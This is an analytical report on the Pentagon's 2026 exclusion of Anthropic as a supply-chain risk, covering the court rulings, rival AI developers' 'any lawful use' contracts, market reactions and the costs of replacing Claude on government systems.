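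A restriction can also exceed the president's authority over federal purchasing. In 2021 President Biden required federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19, relying on a 1949 law that lets the president set purchasing policy for the sake of "economy and efficiency". The Fifth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts ruled that the law did not, or probably did not, authorize the requirement. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, reasoning that a healthy workforce delivers on time, but it later withdrew its decision because Biden had ended the requirement. The Supreme Court never settled the question.

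These cases suggest that a condition is most likely to be lawful when it concerns the product the government is buying. The "any lawful use" term clearly does, since it determines what the Pentagon may do with a model it pays for. Data protection terms qualify for the same reason. The invented clause in the previous section, which requires safety testing before a model goes to "any customer", is a less clear case. The government could argue that it is buying the same model and needs it tested. A developer could reply that the government, as a buyer, has no interest in when other customers receive the model. A ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is much harder to defend as a purchasing decision.

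Trump's order to all federal agencies raised a similar question, but Anthropic's claim failed because of how the company framed it. Anthropic argued that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. It mentioned four procurement laws only in passing and did not sue for a violation of any of them, which Judge Lin ruled was not enough. Anthropic still won against most of the agencies that had made a final decision to drop Claude, because they were carrying out an order she had found retaliatory.

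### The two rulings compared

The table compares Judge Lin's ruling of 27 August with the D.C. Circuit majority's ruling of 25 September.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Designation under review | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Is Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No, because nothing suggests it is an adversary that would commit sabotage | Yes, because "manipulate" requires no bad motive |
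| Advance notice | The Constitution required it, and there was no emergency | Its absence was harmless, and Anthropic could respond afterwards |
| Cause of the exclusion | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of a contract term |
| Contractor ban | No legal basis | Not at issue |
| Result | Designation set aside and agencies forbidden to carry out the orders | Exclusion upheld |

Both results can stand because the courts reviewed different designations. Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over challenges to Section 4713 exclusions, so Judge Lin could not have lifted that designation. The courts' different conclusions about supply-chain risk are also compatible, since a company can "manipulate" a product without being an "adversary".

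The real conflict is over speech and due process, where both courts were applying the same Constitution. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, after the same dispute, so it is hard to see how one could punish speech and the other merely enforce a contract term. The courts may have differed partly because they were judging different measures. Judge Lin also had to consider Trump's order and the contractor ban, which contained the angriest language and went furthest beyond military needs. Those two measures could reasonably be seen as retaliation even if the Pentagon's exclusion was not. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, though, because she also found retaliation in the Section 3252 designation itself.

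Neither of the spring rulings was a final decision on legality, so they conflicted less than they seemed to. In March, Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was likely to win and would suffer lasting harm in the meantime. The Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* then blocked the agencies, and anyone acting with them, from enforcing the measures. In April, the D.C. Circuit acknowledged that the case raised "novel and difficult questions", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It agreed to hear the case quickly but refused to suspend the exclusion, mainly because it gave more weight to the Pentagon's control over its AI supply during a war than to a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company.

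### The request for a rehearing

In its October petition, Anthropic asks the D.C. Circuit to reject the majority's definition, which the company says would let the defense secretary exclude any contractor "absent any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. According to Bot Mutiny, the company contends that the ruling conflicts with Supreme Court decisions, the D.C. Circuit's own precedents and Judge Lin's judgment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes a broader warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

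The due process argument may be Anthropic's best route to a rehearing. A main reason for a full appeals court to rehear a case is to keep its decisions consistent, and the *Hesai* ruling was only weeks old. The conflict with Judge Lin's ruling matters less here, since she sits on a trial court in another circuit. If the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling, two appeals courts would disagree about the same events, and the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take the case.

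The full court had not announced a decision on the petition by 20 November, when Morse wrote about it. If the court agreed to rehear the case, the D.C. Circuit's rules would cancel the panel's judgment but ordinarily not its opinion, so other agencies could still cite the majority's reasoning while the full court reconsidered. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic would also stay in force unless the court suspended it.

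### What a lawful exclusion would need

Under the D.C. Circuit majority's reading, an agency head can exclude an American developer without showing that the developer is hostile. The agency head needs evidence that the developer's restrictions could stop a model from working as the agency intends, and must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. If the agency head also finds an urgent security need, the agency can exclude the developer first and give it notice and a chance to respond afterwards. An agency that wants to exclude a domestic company therefore has good reason to use Section 4713, since any challenge must go to the D.C. Circuit, which set this precedent.

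Under Judge Lin's reading, Section 3252 requires much more. The Pentagon would need concrete grounds to suspect covert sabotage and an assessment by the official named in its regulation, and it would have to give Congress a real discussion of alternatives. Without a specific emergency, it would have to show the developer its unclassified evidence and consider the reply before acting. It would also have to show that it was not punishing criticism, which is difficult if the defense secretary has already denounced the company online. The Pentagon could rarely meet this standard in a dispute over contract terms.

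Under either reading, the Pentagon could have used its ordinary contract powers to stop using Claude and required the "any lawful use" term in new contracts. An article in Lawfare argues that the government doesn't need "extraordinary powers to break up with a vendor". These steps are slower when many contractors use a model, and a company can challenge them as retaliation, but officials can take them without calling the company a security risk.

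If the Pentagon considered those steps inadequate, it could have given Anthropic the 30 days' notice that Section 4713 normally requires, answered the company's objections in writing, and limited the exclusion to its own systems and its contractors' work on them. That would have removed the main procedural objections in both courts, though not the dispute over what "manipulate" means. It would also have added little delay, since the Pentagon was already allowing itself 180 days to remove Claude.

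## Judging whether developers change their conduct

A lawful restriction can still fail to change a developer's behavior. The threat of exclusion works only if the developer expects to lose more by refusing than by complying, and in 2026 the Pentagon's AI suppliers weighed those losses very differently.

### A decision rule

A developer that cares only about money complies if the expected loss from refusing, D + p(R + K), is greater than the full cost of complying, C + G.

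- **D** is the loss that follows a refusal whatever the courts decide. It is mainly the government's own contract, since an agency can lawfully buy from someone else.
- **R** is the other revenue at risk, including spillover.
- **K** is the extra cost of raising capital. A fall in valuation that merely reflects lost sales belongs in R, or the same loss counts twice.
- **p** is the chance that the measure survives in court.
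- **C** is the cost of losing staff and customers who object to complying.
- **G** is the goodwill that the developer would gain by refusing, and gives up by complying.

In this example, two developers face the same threat. All the figures are invented, and the amounts are profits over the same few years.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| D | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| R + K | $3.0 billion | $3.0 billion |
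| p | 40% | 40% |
| Expected loss from refusing | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| C | $1.2 billion | $0.3 billion |
| G | $0.5 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Cost of complying | $1.7 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Decision | Refuses | Complies |

Developer A would give way only if the measure had more than a 53% chance of surviving in court. Developer B would give way at anything above 10%, so even a legally weak threat is enough. A government that threatens every supplier in the same way should therefore expect some to refuse and others to give way.

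Real developers also have principles, which an analyst can count as part of C. But an analyst who sets C after seeing the decision can make the rule fit any outcome, so a fair test needs outside evidence of what the developer lost by complying, such as resignations and canceled subscriptions.

### What Anthropic gave up and what it kept

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in talks that began months before Hegseth's ultimatum, so the Pentagon probably won these concessions through its ordinary bargaining power as a large customer, without needing to threaten exclusion. Sarah Heck also testified that Anthropic had offered to state in the contract that it had no right to veto lawful operational decisions.

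Anthropic told the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that dropping the last two restrictions would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". The blogger thezvi writes in *A Tale of Three Contracts* that Anthropic was willing either to continue under its existing contract or let the Pentagon end it. Losing the contract was therefore not much of a threat, so the pressure had to come from the danger to Anthropic's other business and funding.

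Of the measures that threatened this business, the contractor ban put the most revenue at risk but had the weakest legal basis, while the much narrower Section 4713 exclusion has survived so far. An analyst should therefore multiply the loss from each measure by its own chance of survival. Applying the narrower exclusion's chance of survival to Krishna Rao's estimate of "multiple billions" would greatly exaggerate the pressure on Anthropic.

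Trump and Hegseth also weakened their own threat by presenting the break as permanent, because a developer that believes them has nothing to gain by complying afterwards.

Emil Michael was still negotiating on 4 March, when he wrote in an email that he had essentially restored Anthropic's wording on bulk data collection and now needed only one change, from "only as permitted under" to "in accordance with". The first phrase probably requires a law that allows the collection, while the second requires only that no law forbids it. Both sides had evidently moved by then, so the email is weak evidence that the exclusion was forcing Anthropic to yield. Judge Lin thought it plausible that the government would have made a quiet deal after publicly punishing the company, but the two sides never reached one.

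### What its rivals agreed to

Anthropic's three main rivals all accepted some version of the "any lawful use" term for classified work.

| Developer | Date of agreement, 2026 | Permitted use | Known limits | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | By 23 February | "All lawful use" | None made public | Unknown |
| OpenAI | 27 February, with surveillance terms added by 2 March | "All lawful purposes" | Existing legal limits on autonomous weapons, and a ban on deliberate domestic surveillance | OpenAI's filters, cloud-only access, its own cleared staff and a right to terminate |
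| Google | 27 April | "Any lawful government purpose" | The models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | No veto, and Google must adjust its safety settings on request |

xAI went first. A senior official said that one of the three had accepted the standard at every level of classification, and a source identified it as xAI, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). Four days later, a defense official confirmed a signed agreement to Axios for *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). xAI did not comment. Its founder, Elon Musk, had mocked rivals' approaches to safety as "woke", so the company probably saw little cost in complying.

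On 9 February, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would join GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon was asking for "all lawful uses". Albergotti (2026) reported in *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* that the company had spent months considering whether its employees would accept this. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated classified work separately. On 23 February, a source told Axios that the two sides were "not close to getting a deal", but they signed one four days later, on the day of Trump's order against Anthropic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed".

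OpenAI published part of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). OpenAI's red lines include both of Anthropic's, plus a third against high-stakes automated decisions. But the contract forbids the model to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Warren (2026) pointed out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons, and that the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in the rules in force at signing. The published wording gives the date of the weapons directive but includes no statement that later changes have no effect.

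OpenAI relies more on technology than on contract wording. It provides the model only through the cloud and argues that this rules out fully autonomous weapons, because those need a model on the device itself. It also runs and updates its own filters, and OpenAI employees with security clearances work with the military. This gives OpenAI more control over a model in use than Anthropic had over Claude, although one of the Pentagon's original reasons for designating Anthropic was fear that the company might interfere during an operation. OpenAI's control may also conflict with the White House's June memorandum, since a stricter filter could count as a material modification made without the government's approval.

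Within days, by 2 March, OpenAI and the Pentagon had added to their terms a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance, including tracking Americans through commercially purchased data. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) cites legal experts who said current law lets the government buy such data and analyze it with AI. If they are right, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI the kind of limit on lawful uses that it had refused to accept from Anthropic.

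The word "intentionally" weakens this limit. A former Pentagon official called it "the get out of jail free card" in an interview with The Intercept (2026). Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, doubted that the contract included another promised safeguard, which would keep the tools from Pentagon spy agencies. Carson was not neutral, because he co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds.

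Google's terms appear to be the weakest known. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. He found no guarantee against mass surveillance like the one OpenAI seemed to have, but cautioned that less of OpenAI's contract was public and that other clauses might undermine its assurances. Google told Axios that it remained committed to the "consensus" against both uses without appropriate human oversight (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). This is a statement of policy, and experts doubt that the contract obliges the Pentagon to follow it.

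### How customers responded

Anthropic's refusal brought it many new users. Lee (2026), in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, cites estimates from the data company Sensor Tower. US users uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before. Claude's US downloads rose by 37% on 27 February and by another 51% the next day, when it became the most downloaded app in Apple's US store. On 2 March it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

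These percentages make the shift look larger than it was. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13% on 28 February, a Saturday, but the decline was only about 2% compared with the previous week. ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's. 9to5Mac called the backlash "short-lived" when ChatGPT regained first place in the store.

Claude was also rising in Apple's App Store before the dispute came to a head, from 124th on 28 January to the top 20 by early February, according to Market Realist. The site quotes Anthropic as saying that paid subscribers had more than doubled in 2026, but some of them must have joined for reasons other than the dispute. ChatGPT's share of daily US users had already fallen from 69.1% to 45.3% in the year to January.

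*Pathways to AGI* (2026) interprets the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and its market may be aligned. A few days of downloads cannot establish that. Anthropic would need 625,000 extra subscribers at $20 a month to replace the $150 million a year of Pentagon business it expected to lose, and more than eight million to replace $2 billion, the low end of Rao's estimate. Public goodwill could plausibly make up for the lost contract, but not for a serious loss of business customers.

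The backlash did more to change OpenAI's behavior. Nolan reports employee dissent, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation. Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026) reports that Altman had told staff beforehand that the deal might not "look good" in the short term. He later apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The surveillance terms added by 2 March suggest that complying had hurt the company more than it expected.

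### Four different outcomes

Officials can claim success when contract terms change, but the developer may not have changed its model, become less outspoken or changed its views.

Contract terms changed the most. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the eight agreements of 1 May, which did not include Anthropic, are "for lawful operational use". In July, Warren asked Hegseth for the text of all eight and asked whether any company had received terms that the Pentagon did not offer Anthropic.

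**Model behavior** is much harder to judge. Axios reported in February that OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified systems, so some of the change came before the exclusion. The best evidence about classified models is disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes a contract file that calls for OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the file was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. OpenAI says the file was a draft and that the company rejected the phrase.

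A separate document shows that both sides agreed on 6 February to some expanded version of the contract. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted its text. These papers are good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but they do not establish what OpenAI delivered. The Pentagon could find out by giving the same lawful military tasks to OpenAI's models from before and after the agreement and comparing their refusals.

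**Public speech** includes published policies, lobbying and criticism. The largest policy changes came before the dispute. OpenAI dropped its ban on "military and warfare" uses in 2024, and Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. After the exclusion, OpenAI told the government and said publicly that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic kept criticizing the Pentagon in court. More than a week after Trump's order, The Intercept described Carson's group, which lobbies for AI safety regulation, as partly funded by Anthropic.

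Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told Judge Lin that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" about the technology's dangers, and trade associations said their members feared similar treatment. But court briefs are a poor measure of a chilling effect, because people who have been silenced do not sign them. A better test would count how often AI companies criticized the Pentagon before and after February, and compare that with how often they criticized other agencies.

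Replacing a supplier that rejects a term can look like persuasion in the statistics. If three of four suppliers accept a term and the government excludes the fourth, the share accepting it rises from 75% to 100%, although no company has changed its position. xAI, for example, had already accepted the Pentagon's standard before the exclusion. The number of signatories is also weak evidence of whether they can do the excluded supplier's work. One of the eight, Reflection, had not yet publicly released a model when it signed, according to Warren.

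### Did the exclusion deter other developers?

The case for deterrence rests mainly on timing. Before the exclusion, an unnamed source, apparently an official, told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was a useful way to "set the tone" for talks with the other three. OpenAI then signed within days and Google within two months. Nolan writes that Google can argue that refusing would have carried significant legal and business risks. That argument was much weaker before the government had punished anyone for refusing. Since then, no other large developer is known to have refused the term.

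Google's treatment of its staff also fits this view. In 2018, employee protests led the company to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. In 2026, close to 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and the number later grew to around a thousand. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. The threat may have made refusing the deal worse for Google than angering its workforce.

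But employee opposition had become less of a deterrent for other reasons too. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs had weakened employees and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists after the earlier protest. A current researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the new deal. Google might have signed the same contract without any threat.

The opposing view is that the exclusion showed the threat had limited effect. Anthropic did not give in, and its revenue and valuation kept growing while it fought in court. OpenAI obtained a further limit on surveillance after the exclusion. Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Because Google withdrew before the exclusion, its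 decision shows that it had limits of its own but not that the threat failed to change them.

Anthropic's rivals also had a commercial reason to sign, because its exclusion opened a market to them. Until xAI's deal, Claude was the only frontier model on the military's classified systems. The act of signing therefore doesn't show whether a company acted out of fear or to win a competitor's business. Google told the Washington Examiner that it was proud to join a "broad consortium" of suppliers (*Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*, 2026), which fits either motive.

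The evidence for deterrence is strongest for Google and weakest for xAI, which had agreed before the exclusion. OpenAI is in between, because it had accepted military work but was still hesitating over classified use. Drafts of the companies' agreements from before and after 27 February would help show whether the exclusion changed what they asked for. If, for example, Google had asked for binding limits in January and dropped them in March, the exclusion would be a likely cause. Biddle reports that the government had not yet released Google's and xAI's classified-network agreements.

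According to a press report Warren cited, officials hoped the eight agreements would also push Anthropic to accept "any lawful use". Each new supplier makes Anthropic easier to replace, but can also give it a reason to refuse, because it is left as the only well-known developer for customers who object to the term.

### A purchasing rule that outlasted its contracts

Ordinary purchasing rules can have lasting effects, and the best evidence comes from affirmative action. From 1965 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025, an executive order required US government contractors to make active efforts to hire from underrepresented groups. The economist Conrad Miller studied the results in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action* (2017), using employers' reports to the government from 1978 to 2004.

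Companies became contractors in different years, and many later stopped. Miller used these differences in timing to compare workforce changes at workplaces that came under the rule, or left it, with changes elsewhere. Five years after a workplace first came under the rule, the rule had raised the Black share of its employees by an average of 0.8 percentage points, or eight more Black employees in a workplace of 1,000.

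The share kept growing at a similar pace after a workplace was no longer subject to the rule. Miller argues that this was partly because the rule had led employers to screen applicants better. Once a company has paid for a better hiring process, it has little reason to go back to the old one. The continued growth also makes it less likely that contract revenue explains the whole effect, because that revenue stops when the contracts end.

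The rule differed from the exclusion of Anthropic in ways that probably helped it last. It applied to every sizable contractor, so complying did not disadvantage a company against rivals bidding for the same work. It had been in place for years, which made new procedures worth setting up. An employer could also comply without publicly giving up a position that its staff and customers admired. The government punished Anthropic alone, at short notice and in public, which made it harder for the company to back down.

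The "any lawful use" term is closer to the rule Miller studied, because Hegseth applied it to all the Pentagon's AI contracts. But a developer can accept it without building anything new, and can ask for its old restrictions back when the contract ends. The investments that come with the contracts, such as versions of a model trained for military work and engineers stationed with the forces, are more likely to last. A Google researcher told Nolan that the agreements could become the norm and make stricter terms much harder to win later, when the models are more capable.

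## Counting the costs to the government and its other suppliers

A government that excludes a leading supplier has to replace the product and test the replacement, and its staff work more slowly while they get used to it. It then has fewer companies to buy from, and those companies now know how much a dispute with the government can cost them.

Suppose a military office has 2,000 analysts using software built on Claude and must switch to another model. The figures in the table are invented.

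| Cost | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding the software | 40 engineers for six months, at $250,000 a year each | $5.0 million |
| Security testing | One-off cost | $2.0 million |
| Slower work | 2,000 analysts losing 2 hours a week for 12 weeks, at $80 an hour | $3.8 million |
| Higher bids | 3% more on the $200 million the whole agency spends on AI each year | $6.0 million a year |

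The first three costs are one-time and total $10.8 million. The higher bids cost $30 million over five years because they affect everything the agency buys, not just the replacement for Claude. They are also the hardest cost to detect, since no company lists political risk as a separate item in its bid.

A fair count includes only what the exclusion caused. If the office already planned to make its software work with several models, most of the $5 million is not a cost of excluding Anthropic. The count should also not include the same money twice. If a contractor spends $1 million removing Claude and then raises its price by $1 million, it has passed the cost on, so the total is still $1 million.

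Accounts of the Anthropic exclusion mostly give dates and percentages, not dollar amounts. Neither Vincent's September report on the Pentagon's progress nor the briefs in which trade associations described their members' work include a cost figure. An auditor could estimate the one-off costs from contract changes, testing bills and engineers' timesheets.

### Removing Claude from government systems

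Civilian agencies moved fastest. The record before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California shows that the Department of Homeland Security ordered firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools and the Treasury had lost access to the models by the end of the first week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and on 2 March it told staff to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which an agency planning an orderly change would have done before the announcement.

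Some users lost Claude for only five weeks, until GSA restored it to its chat service on 3 April. Someone who used Claude to edit memos could have switched to ChatGPT in an afternoon, but switching would have been much harder for a team that had built its own tools on Claude.

The Pentagon could not move that quickly. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), published 12 days before the exclusion, reported that an official conceded Claude would be difficult to replace because rivals were "just behind" in specialized government uses. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, which was generating and ranking targets in the campaign against Iran, and that the military would keep using Claude until a replacement was ready.

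On 17 March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to start moving the Iran operations off Claude (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Three days later a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that his service would not use Claude in Maven (Rozouvan and Barton, *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*). The difference suggests that how hard Claude was to remove depended less on the software than on whether a unit was relying on it in combat. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026).

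Much of the delay came from the Pentagon's own procedures. Engineers have to disconnect each integration separately, and a new model must pass security reviews before it goes onto a classified system. One person interviewed by Scientific American said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes "months and months and months". Users also have to learn how the new model fails. An analyst who knows that Claude tends to miss a certain kind of detail can check for it, but doesn't yet know what to check for in Grok. Switching models therefore makes mistakes more likely as well as taking time, and the safety risk is greatest during a war.

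The March removal order prohibited waivers, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade groups filed together. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant a temporary exemption, in "rare and extraordinary circumstances", and the unit requesting it had to show that it had no viable alternative.

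On 10 September, about a week after the 180-day deadline, Emil Michael told reporters that the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that about 90% of classified work had moved. The rest was therefore either exempt or late.

Michael said the change had "been great" and that Maven users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than both. He had a strong incentive to say so, and the comparison may be unfair because users could have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude. But the gap that worried officials in February may well have closed, since rival models improved during those months.

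Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, which could not run agents or connect to an email inbox. Those limits would make any model less useful, so the comparison is not a good measure of what the Pentagon lost.

Michael also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, because the leading developer changes from month to month. This is a good reason to add suppliers, and the Pentagon would have had to pay for some of that work even without the dispute. It is a weaker reason to remove a supplier, because if four developers were equally likely to be in the lead, a buyer that excluded one would lack the best model a quarter of the time.

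### What contractors had to do

The removal order gave contracting officers 30 days to notify contractors, who then had to confirm in writing within 180 days that they had complied. TechNet said the Pentagon was in practice asking for this confirmation within days or weeks. A contractor had to find every use of Claude in its Pentagon work, design a replacement, and certify the result under each affected contract. The four groups reported "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray", and said some members had found no workable substitute for certain tasks. In some cases, replacing Claude would take at least six months.

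The hardest uses of Claude to trace are those that can't be detected in the finished product. The *Brief of Amicus Curiae of the Association for Competitive Technology (ACT)* (2026), written on behalf of small software companies, gives the example of a two-person startup that sells logistics software to a defense contractor and used Claude to write its testing software. It also describes a developer whose program relies on more than 800 open-source packages. Any of the packages' volunteer maintainers might have used Claude, and the developer has no way to find out.

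Searching for code written by Claude would probably add little security. Such code is ordinary text, and using it does not give Anthropic access to the finished program. The code could contain flaws, but so could code written by a person, and reviewers would look for both in the same way. Removing Claude can weaken security, because some of TechNet's members use it to find vulnerabilities in their own products.

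Small companies are less able to absorb the work. ACT expects some to run parallel development teams, one using Claude and one working without it, to serve both private customers and the Pentagon. It says its members would never recover these costs, even if a court later overturned the ban.

Both briefs are from April and support Anthropic's case. They rely on members' accounts but don't name the companies or give the number affected. They are good evidence of the kinds of work the exclusion created, but not of the amount. Some of that work may also have gone beyond what the law required, because companies that the formal designations did not cover still feared Hegseth's contractor ban.

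That uncertainty lasted into the autumn. A week after the California court set aside one designation, Michael posted that Anthropic was still a designated risk for the Pentagon and "for the Defense Industrial Base", meaning its contractors (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026)). He was right about the Section 4713 designation, but contractors reading only the post could not tell which uses they still had to stop.

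### Whether suppliers will stay away or charge more

The technology groups' larger argument is that such disputes could discourage companies from selling to the government in future. Since 1994, Congress has told agencies to buy commercial products where they can, because ready-made technology is quicker and cheaper to acquire than custom-built technology. Suppliers usually sell these products on their ordinary commercial terms. TechNet argues that if a disagreement over those terms can end in a security designation, companies will "rationally recalculate" whether government business is worth the risk. ACT predicts that small developers will choose outdated tools that are unlikely to attract official attention.

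Suppose a company sells the government $20 million of software a year and expects a 1% chance each year of a dispute that would cost it $100 million in other business. To cover that risk, it would have to charge the government an extra $1 million a year, or 5% more. If it had no private customers, it would need to add almost nothing. The threat of disputes spilling over into private business gives the government power over large commercial developers, but it also makes them more expensive to buy from.

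So far there is little sign that frontier developers are avoiding government work. The Pentagon signed agreements with eight AI companies two months after excluding Anthropic. In the autumn, OpenAI and Anthropic itself renewed their civilian deals at large discounts. These companies have strong reasons to accept the risk, since government work brings prestige and gives Anthropic's rivals a chance to replace Claude. A specialist firm that earns little from the Pentagon might decide not to bid, and its absence would be hard to notice. A count of bidders for similar software contracts before and after February would be better evidence than either the briefs or the eight Pentagon agreements.

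The trade groups also had support from outside the software industry. According to an Associated Press story in Newsday, 22 former high-ranking military officials asked a federal court to block the designation, as did Microsoft. The officials included former secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force, who had been responsible for equipping those services.

### Mythos and the limits of leverage

A threat to stop buying is most persuasive when the supplier believes the buyer can manage without the product. In February the Pentagon could not stop quickly, which may be why Michael kept negotiating after the designation. The Pentagon would have been in a stronger position if it had put a second model on its classified systems before issuing the ultimatum.

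Anthropic's release of Mythos in April gave the government a new reason to deal with the company. Anthropic had briefed senior officials on the model beforehand, and it paid for work to secure critical software at no cost to national security customers. NASA was reportedly among the agencies using Mythos, though it had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services less than two months earlier. The White House budget office was reportedly preparing rules to let other agencies use the model too. On 21 April, President Trump said a deal for Pentagon use was "possible", according to a CNBC headline cited by TechNet.

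The government then struggled to settle on a policy. On 10 June, *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that agencies were clamoring for new AI tools but the White House had not said whether they could use Anthropic's. Two weeks later, parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, a newer version. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026) connected the loss to the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, which covers the agency. The Commerce Department's export order may also have contributed, because Anthropic had disabled the model for all customers on 12 June and the order was still in force.

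The exclusion came at a bad time. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, was warning that frontier AI could soon speed up both cyberattacks and the defense against them. The allies were describing a general danger, not criticizing the exclusion. But if they were right, losing a strong defensive tool without an equal replacement could leave the agency more exposed to cyberattacks.

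In late August the California judge wrote that the government was still discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts". She took this as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. The discussions also show that an exclusion is hard to maintain when the excluded company keeps making things the government wants. The Pentagon became less dependent on one product when it replaced Claude in Maven, but it can come to depend on any new model Anthropic releases.

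### What the government gets for the money

The government argues that replacing Claude is worth the cost because it provides assurance that a tool will work when a commander needs it. The Justice Department warned in March that a supplier with a veto over how the military uses its model could "preemptively alter the behavior of its model" before or during combat, as quoted in The Deep Dive's *DOJ Responds to Anthropic in Pentagon Lawsuit, Calls Blacklist ‘Lawful and Reasonable’*.

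The America First Policy Institute argued that private companies should not "dictate the terms of war" (O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*). Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche called the D.C. Circuit's April decision to leave the Section 4713 designation in force "a resounding victory for military readiness", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. A critic of the designation accepted in Lawfare that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" from the government's point of view.

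This argument holds even if the Pentagon does not want the uses that Anthropic prohibits. The government told the court that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*). But suppose an intelligence team lawfully collects a foreign network's messages and finds that thousands of Americans have written to it. People could disagree about whether searching those messages counts as mass surveillance. Under Anthropic's terms, the team might have to ask the company, while under the "any lawful use" term it would ask the Pentagon's own lawyers, so the military would not have to share its plans with a supplier.

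Whether replacing Claude is worth the expense depends on how much it reduces the risk of a serious failure. In a hypothetical case where the replacement costs $50 million and a failure at a critical moment would do $5 billion of harm, making that failure one percentage point less likely would cover the cost. Anthropic could not alter or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems, so the exclusion removed less risk than the Justice Department's warning implied. It did remove the risk that Anthropic would refuse to supply a later model, or would train it in ways the Pentagon did not want.

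In a declaration quoted by TechNet, Michael said the Pentagon was also still assessing whether Anthropic's products "may contain technical exploits", possibly planted by foreign nationals. TechNet took this as an admission that the Pentagon had found none. A cautious buyer might investigate anyway, but it would have to investigate any replacement products too.

The replacements also differ in how much assurance they offer. OpenAI keeps control of its own filters and can terminate its agreement, so moving a task from Claude to ChatGPT leaves the Pentagon dependent on OpenAI's discretion instead of Anthropic's. Google agreed to adjust its safety settings on request, which gives the Pentagon more control. Having several models ready protects the Pentagon against a refusal by any one of them, whatever its contract says. The Pentagon could have had that protection while keeping Claude for tasks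 clearly outside the two disputed uses.
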